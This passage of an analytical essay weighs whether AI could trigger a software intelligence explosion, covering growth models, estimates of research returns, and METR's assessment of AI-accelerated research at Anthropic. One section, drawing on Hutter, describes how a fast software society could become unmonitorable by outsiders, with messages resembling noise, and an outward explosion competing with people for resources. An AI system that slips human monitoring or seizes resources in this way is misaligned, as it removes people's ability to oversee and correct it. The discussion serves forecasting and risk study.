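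World output followed a similar pattern. *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doubling times based on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. The doubling that ended in 1940 took 40 years, the next took 20, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. The doubling after that took 20 years, so growth had stopped accelerating.

Hanson's best hyperbolic fit to world output, in a paper he revised in 2000, became infinite in 2004. He rejected it because it matched the data much less well than his growth modes. Roodman tried again with an equation that includes random shocks, so that an epidemic, for example, could delay an invention by centuries. He estimated the equivalent of φ = 1.55 in the growth equation. His median date for infinite output is 2047, and he calculated a probability of about 10^−69 that output never becomes infinite.

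That tiny probability holds only if the equation is right. The chance that the equation is wrong is far larger, as Roodman recognises when he notes that its result conflicts with the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could either grow enormously or collapse. He also argues that economists can explain accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, which their models usually produce only by assumption. A plainer account of his work on Open Philanthropy's website adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. That is a fair reason not to assume that the present slowdown is permanent, but it is not evidence that the slowdown will end by 2047.

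Better statistical methods may not settle the matter. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman wrote that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than verbal debate. Sandberg describes how Theodore Modis and Kurzweil read the same data in opposite ways. Modis collected turning points in evolution and history and found that they fitted an S-shaped curve, with the present near the middle. Kurzweil replotted them and concluded that the rate of major change doubles every decade.

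Forecasts about AI have a much shorter record. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%.

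The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The 15 individual predictions average 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. The group's comparison with METR's task horizons also depends on the choice of forecast. Progress was slightly faster than in a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as on the graph it had published, which contained an error.

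By August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimated the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. At 75% of the scenario's pace, companies would have an "automated coder" in mid-2027. This is an AI system useful enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Some of the scenario's predictions about institutions had failed. For example, China had not merged its AI projects, and AI companies' security was weaker than the scenario described.

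This is a respectable record for such a bold scenario, although its own authors graded it. A forecast like this can depend heavily on the present value of a quantity that nobody has measured well. The update includes a simple model of how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. One author estimates that they now work twice as fast as they would without AI, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the extra speed takes 21 months to rise from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed.

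The same calculation gives 44 months if engineers work only 1.04 times as fast, the low end of a METR study, and 13 months if they work four times as fast, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The paper also reports that its main model mistakenly left out the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms. Adding it made very fast progress less likely, and the paper warns that the model may be missing similar delays.

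All these tests cover periods when people still directed the research. Even a perfect score would show only that forecasters understood progress up to human level.

### What an outside observer could measure

Beyond human level, people might not be able to tell whether a forecast had come true. In his 2012 paper, Hutter asks what people outside a society of software minds would see as it kept getting more computing power. He distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources increase rapidly, from an explosion of intelligence.

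Suppose faster computers run a whole virtual world, both its inhabitants and their surroundings, a thousand times as fast. The inhabitants notice no change unless they look outside, where everything seems to have slowed down. People outside see them do a thousand years' work in a year, but each inhabitant makes the same decisions as before. If the extra computing power is used to run more inhabitants instead, the society may invent more each year without any individual becoming more intelligent. If a mind speeds up but its surroundings do not, it has longer to think about each observation and may decide better, though perhaps only up to a limit, because it gets no additional information.

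Hutter suggests that outsiders could at first record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Eventually they could monitor only coarse physical or statistical properties. Even the society's messages might look like random noise, as perfectly compressed data does. Outsiders could therefore check a forecast of energy use or the number of computers, but would have no direct way to check a forecast of intelligence.

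People might also see an intelligence explosion when none had occurred. Sandberg formalises a suggestion by Yudkowsky that people are bad at distinguishing levels of intelligence far below their own. If machine intelligence rises at a constant rate, people will notice little for a long time and then see what looks like a sudden jump as machines pass through the human range.

Whether intelligence explodes can depend on how it is measured. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises at a constant rate from 0 to 1, which is perfect play, over one year and then stops. If its intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, the same program, playing the same moves, becomes infinitely intelligent after one year. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible, and his own general measure of intelligence also has a maximum. He doubts that humans are close to that maximum but cannot rule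 it out.

Growth models avoid this problem when they forecast quantities with natural units, such as calculations per second, where everyone agrees what "twice as much" means. The problem returns when someone treats the result as a forecast of intelligence. Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of computers is implausible even if algorithms improve, whereas in the software model efficiency becomes infinite under those conditions whenever r is above 1. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the model measures efficiency, and Hutter doubts that giving the same answers faster makes a program more intelligent.

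### Fast growth and human welfare

A reliable forecast of how fast computing power will grow would still be useful to legislators, even if they could not use it to predict what the computers would do. If computing power doubled every month, it would grow 4,096-fold during the year it took to pass a law. Legislators who knew this in advance would know that they had to act sooner or write rules that did not depend on present conditions.

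Hutter describes two ways total computing power could grow at the same rate. In an inward explosion, the software society turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, and people can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, it turns more and more matter into computers of the same quality, so people have to compete with it for resources. Hutter thinks they could probably only flee, and only for a limited time.

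Growth in output also does not determine who benefits from it. In Hanson's model of a machine economy, the number of machine workers may grow so fast that each has less to consume. If output rises 100-fold and the number of minds rises 1,000-fold, the average mind gets a tenth as much as before. Human wages fall along with the price of the computers that replace workers. People could still become richer if they kept their share of the capital, but they could also lose that share even if the economy grew as forecast.

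## Whether returns to research are high enough

Growth models answer the two objections only if returns to research are high enough. The measure of these returns is r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort. If r is well below 1, machines that do most of the research will speed it up only temporarily, even if they match people at everything. The models would then give little reason to forecast enormous growth beyond human level.

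### The easiest gains come first

In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's essay, Hanson objected that people who improve something usually make the easiest improvements first. An engineer speeding up a program, for example, starts with the change that saves the most time for the least work, and later changes save less time or take more work. Good's argument leaves this out. A more intelligent machine may be a better designer, but the next design may also be harder to find.

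Suppose each machine is 20% better than its predecessor at designing machines. If each improvement is 10% harder than the last, it takes 8% less time, and progress speeds up. If each is 30% harder, it takes 8% more time, and progress slows even though the machines keep getting better at design.

More doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, because billions of human-level minds already exist and many of them work on computers without causing an intelligence explosion, so one more would hardly matter. This is a good argument against a sudden jump on the day the first such machine appears. It is a weaker argument against rapid progress afterwards, because a company can copy the machine as soon as it has the computers to run it, while a new human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train.

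The computer scientist Toby Walsh made six arguments against the singularity in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), and Yampolskiy answered them in *The Singularity May Be Near*. Walsh argued that faster thinking is not the same as better thinking, and that nothing makes the human level a natural tipping point. He also distinguished the ability to do a task from the ability to improve at it, since a chess champion may be a poor coach. Yampolskiy replied that the human level matters because AI research is itself a task, so machines at that level can take it over. This is right for a machine that matches people at everything. It does not show that machines with gaps in their abilities would produce an intelligence explosion, because AI research might be one of the gaps.

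Walsh's other arguments concern diminishing returns, ultimate limits on intelligence, and problems so hard that even exponential growth in computing power makes little difference. If the work needed to plan a schedule doubles with every item added, a computer a million times as fast can handle only 20 more items. Yampolskiy answered that the limits may lie far above human level, and that machines need only outperform people, who face the same hard problems. Both answers help show that superintelligence is possible, but they give little indication of how fast machines would approach it.

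Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machines could keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate. One is that few things have grown at an accelerating rate for long, so anyone who expects intelligence to do so needs unusually strong evidence. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, that bottlenecks limit growth, that physical resources run short, and that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

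*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) provides the standard evidence for Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find. It estimates that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. This is compatible with a high r, the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, while an 18-fold increase in researchers is only about four doublings, so r was roughly 5. For the American economy as a whole, the same kind of calculation gives an r of about 0.3. The general claim that ideas get harder to find therefore cannot settle what r is for AI software.

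Thorstad's point about intelligence and computing power also applies only to how intelligent each machine is. Programs for chess, Go and weather forecasting have needed exponentially more computing power to improve at a steady pace, so another doubling of efficiency may make each machine only slightly more intelligent. But the same doubling lets a company run twice as many machines on its existing computers. The software model requires only the extra machines, provided that more researchers can substitute for better ones.

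### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument needs a premise about the size of the gains, which he called the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then produce a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 such generations, intelligence would be more than a hundred times its starting level, if a scale exists on which such multiples make sense.

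If the thesis fails, the series may raise intelligence very little. For example, if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the whole infinite series raises intelligence by only 21%.

Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing was more intelligent, but the difference in their ability to design computers was far greater, which suggests that design ability rises faster than intelligence. Thorstad objects that this evidence covers only one small range of intelligence at one moment in history, while the argument needs the thesis to hold over many generations of machines. Turing also worked when the field was almost unexplored, and an equally gifted person today might find far less to discover.

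Thorstad is right about the evidence, but his objection does not show that the thesis fails anywhere. A defender can also make a weaker claim, that gains stay proportional for enough generations to reach superintelligence, even if they don't do so forever. The dispute is then about how long the gains last, which a comparison between Turing and other people cannot resolve.

The thesis also concerns a designer's ability, not the difficulty of the next design. Even if ability rises in proportion to intelligence, progress slows when difficulty rises faster. Estimates of r account for both, because they compare the research people did with the improvement it produced.

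### Estimates for AI software

When research effort and the technology both grow at steady rates, r is the doubling time of the effort divided by the doubling time of the technology. For chips, effort doubled about every ten years and density every two years.

The most widely used estimate of r for AI concerns computer vision, software that recognises what is in a picture. Researchers at Epoch AI put r at about 1.4 in that field, but at only about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. They had found that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given performance in computer vision every nine months, so an r of 1.4 implies that research effort doubled about every 12.6 months.

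The nine-month figure is an estimate, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. OpenAI had earlier found that the computation needed to match one result from 2012 halved every 16 months. The table keeps the growth of research effort the same and changes only the rate of improvement.

| Time for efficiency to double | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 1.4 |
| 16 months | 0.8 |
| 25 months | 0.5 |

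Two reasonable ways to measure progress on the same task can therefore put r on opposite sides of the threshold. Measuring research effort adds more uncertainty, because nobody has a record of how many people worked on an algorithm or how good they were.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson relied largely on such estimates in Forethought's 2025 report on a software intelligence explosion. In a paper with Tom Houlden later that year, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson started from the 1.4 for computer vision. He raised it because better training also makes AI systems more capable, not just cheaper, and because developers improve them further after the main training. He lowered it because past researchers had a growing supply of computers, whereas the model holds that supply fixed, and because returns will probably diminish faster as the best ideas run out. His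 final median estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Davidson spread the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 58% chance that r is above 1. This is close to even odds and a fair summary of weak evidence. Several of the adjustments are judgements about quantities nobody has measured.

The adjustment for a growing supply of computers may need to be much larger. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training AI models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed innovations from small models one at a time, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. From the literature, they estimated that other innovations multiplied that gain by less than ten. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer,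 whose advantage grows with the amount of computation used.

A developer with a fixed stock of computers could not run ever larger models to get that part of the gain. Past efficiency growth may therefore overstate what research alone would achieve, which would make an r calculated from it too high. But researchers might discover another design as important as the transformer. One such discovery in eleven years is too little evidence to estimate how often they happen.

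Cunningham and colleagues also calibrate their model, but in a note for METR, two of the paper's nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain relationship is how much an increase in AI capabilities would speed up the discovery of better algorithms, and a software explosion depends on that relationship.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

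Much of the argument in 2026 has been about how strong the feedback loop is today. Naam argues that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, today's would then have a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. An initial 10% improvement in AI would lead to a further improvement of 1% to 2%, followed by ever smaller ones, for a total of between 11% and 12.5%. Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for growth to accelerate by itself.

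A weak loop today does not imply that r is low. Suppose machines do a share f of research, and their work can easily replace people's. Doubling the efficiency of software then multiplies research effort by only 2^f, and the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration becomes

f·r > 1

If r is 1.2, machines would have to do more than 83% of the research for the loop to pass the threshold. A loop strength of 0.2 would then mean that machines do about 17% of it at present, and further automation could take the loop past the threshold. If r is 0.9, no amount of automation is enough. Naam's figure is evidence against the claim that a self-sustaining explosion has already begun, but it doesn't settle whether one will begin later.

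The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas emphasise that each research advance takes more resources than the one before. Whether that stops the loop depends on how fast the cost of a researcher falls. Each doubling of software halves the cost of running an AI researcher. If r = 1.2, this saving more than offsets the extra work needed, and the next doubling costs 11% less than the last. If r = 0.7, the extra work outweighs the saving, and the next doubling costs 35% more.

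Their argument is stronger when applied to everything AI researchers need, including experiments. Better software makes the researchers cheaper to run, but not experiments that have to train a model as large as the computers allow. A company's spending could then shift steadily from generating ideas to testing them.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Published estimates of r come from research that people did mostly without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) provides evidence from a company where AI now does much of the work.

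The investigation lasted from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time researchers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about fifteen people or groups at the company and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models for the work.

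The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR compared growth on this index since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, the last year's progress would have taken about two years.

That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one analysis. Other reasonable choices of method gave figures from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that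 progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI accounts for a majority of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying it was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

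METR also saw no evidence that a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It warned that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the eleven-week investigation as it received more detailed information. A longer investigation might have changed it again.

Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures came from interviews and informal polls on the company's messaging system. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken by another method, and employees may count work they would not have bothered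 to do without AI.

Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR said much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public must therefore trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most, including the 80% figure.

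Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". Because Anthropic holds the data, its analysis could fill some of the gaps, but it would not be independent.

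The finding may also not apply to all kinds of work. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer or another language model can grade. Choosing a research direction is messier work, and if such work has not sped up, the index overstates how much the models have improved at research. Anthropic is also only one company, and perhaps an unusual one, since it has built much of its business on AI that writes software.

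Even with these limits, the study seriously challenges the view that AI was making little difference to AI research. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The team is therefore less likely to have steered the study towards finding one.

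### Why faster progress does not show that r is above 1

Progress can speed up temporarily at any value of r. Suppose that r is 0.7, which is too low for an explosion, and that steady growth in research effort doubles software efficiency once a year. AI tools then suddenly quadruple research effort, which afterwards keeps growing at its old rate. Efficiency doubles 2.1 times in the first year after the change, 1.2 times in the second and 1.1 in the third.

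Someone who measured only the first year would correctly find that progress had doubled and that AI was the whole cause, but the acceleration would already be ending. METR's comparison covers one year, so it fits this scenario as well as one in which progress keeps accelerating.

A longer acceleration would be stronger evidence, though not proof. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more each year just to hold the new pace. In the example with r at 0.7, the boost from AI would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 every year to keep progress at two doublings a year. At r = 1.2, a factor of 1.8 would be enough. Developers might manage either for several years by automating more tasks. The spread of automation would then be keeping the pace high, and the pace would fall once there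 was nothing left to automate, unless r was above 1.

AI progress sometimes accelerates without help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures of AI progress sped up in 2024, around when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single new method can therefore speed up progress for a year or more. METR allows for such causes when it says that AI probably accounts for less of the acceleration in late 2025 than it does now.

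Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the removed evidence, thinks the result is much more important than a doubling sounds. Her argument estimates how much AI must be helping researchers:

1. AI capabilities depend on both algorithms and training computation. If only progress in algorithms has sped up, it has to be more than twice as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. (The factor is 3 if algorithms used to provide half of the progress, and 2.5 if they provided two thirds.)
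2. Better algorithms depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power has not grown faster, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup, Cotra puts the increase at 4 to 9 times.
3. The easy discoveries have been disappearing faster for several months, so today's figure has to be higher, perhaps 10 times.

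Cotra's estimate, which she calls very uncertain, is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's employees report. The agreement lends both figures a little support because they come from different evidence, but neither is precise enough for it to lend much.

A large AI boost to researchers' productivity is also mixed evidence for an explosion. For a given amount of progress, the more AI has helped, the lower the returns to research effort must be. Suppose software doubles three times in a year. If total research effort, including the work of machines, rises fourfold in that year, r (the number of software doublings per doubling of effort) is 1.5. If effort rises eightfold, r is 1, and if it rises sixteenfold, r is 0.75. Someone who accepts that Anthropic's researchers do ten days' work in one has to explain why their models improve only twice as fast. Diminishing returns could explain it, and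 so could limited computing power for experiments.

Karthik Tadepalli's criticism of METR concerns that computing power. METR ruled out training computation as the cause of the acceleration, but a company also uses computers to test ideas before it trains a new model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt for the pace of software progress:

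pace ∝ L^0.55 · K^0.45

L is research labour, whether human or machine, and K is computing power for research. If AI makes each researcher four times as productive and nothing else changes, the pace rises 2.1-fold. The company then has a strong reason to buy more computers, because its researchers have more ideas than they can test. If it also quadruples K, the pace rises fourfold. Allowing for growth of this kind, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half, whereas METR puts it at 80%.

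Part of this disagreement is about whether to count the effect of the added computers as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought them only because AI had made its researchers so productive, one could reasonably do so. But the software model assumes a *fixed* stock of computers, so an acceleration that depended on buying more is weaker evidence for a software explosion either way. It would be evidence for a slower feedback loop that depends on chip factories and company budgets.

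Anthropic's safety policy also distinguishes fast progress from an explosion. It sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which, according to Cotra, is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic stated in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company could meet the conditions Cotra describes with an r of 0.7, which is too low for an explosion.

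To measure r directly, a company could keep its research staff and computers fixed, let its AI systems keep improving their own software, and record whether each doubling took less time than the last. No leading company is likely to stop buying computers to run this experiment. A company could more easily give some teams much less computing power than others and compare their progress, which would at least show how far extra AI labour can replace experiments.
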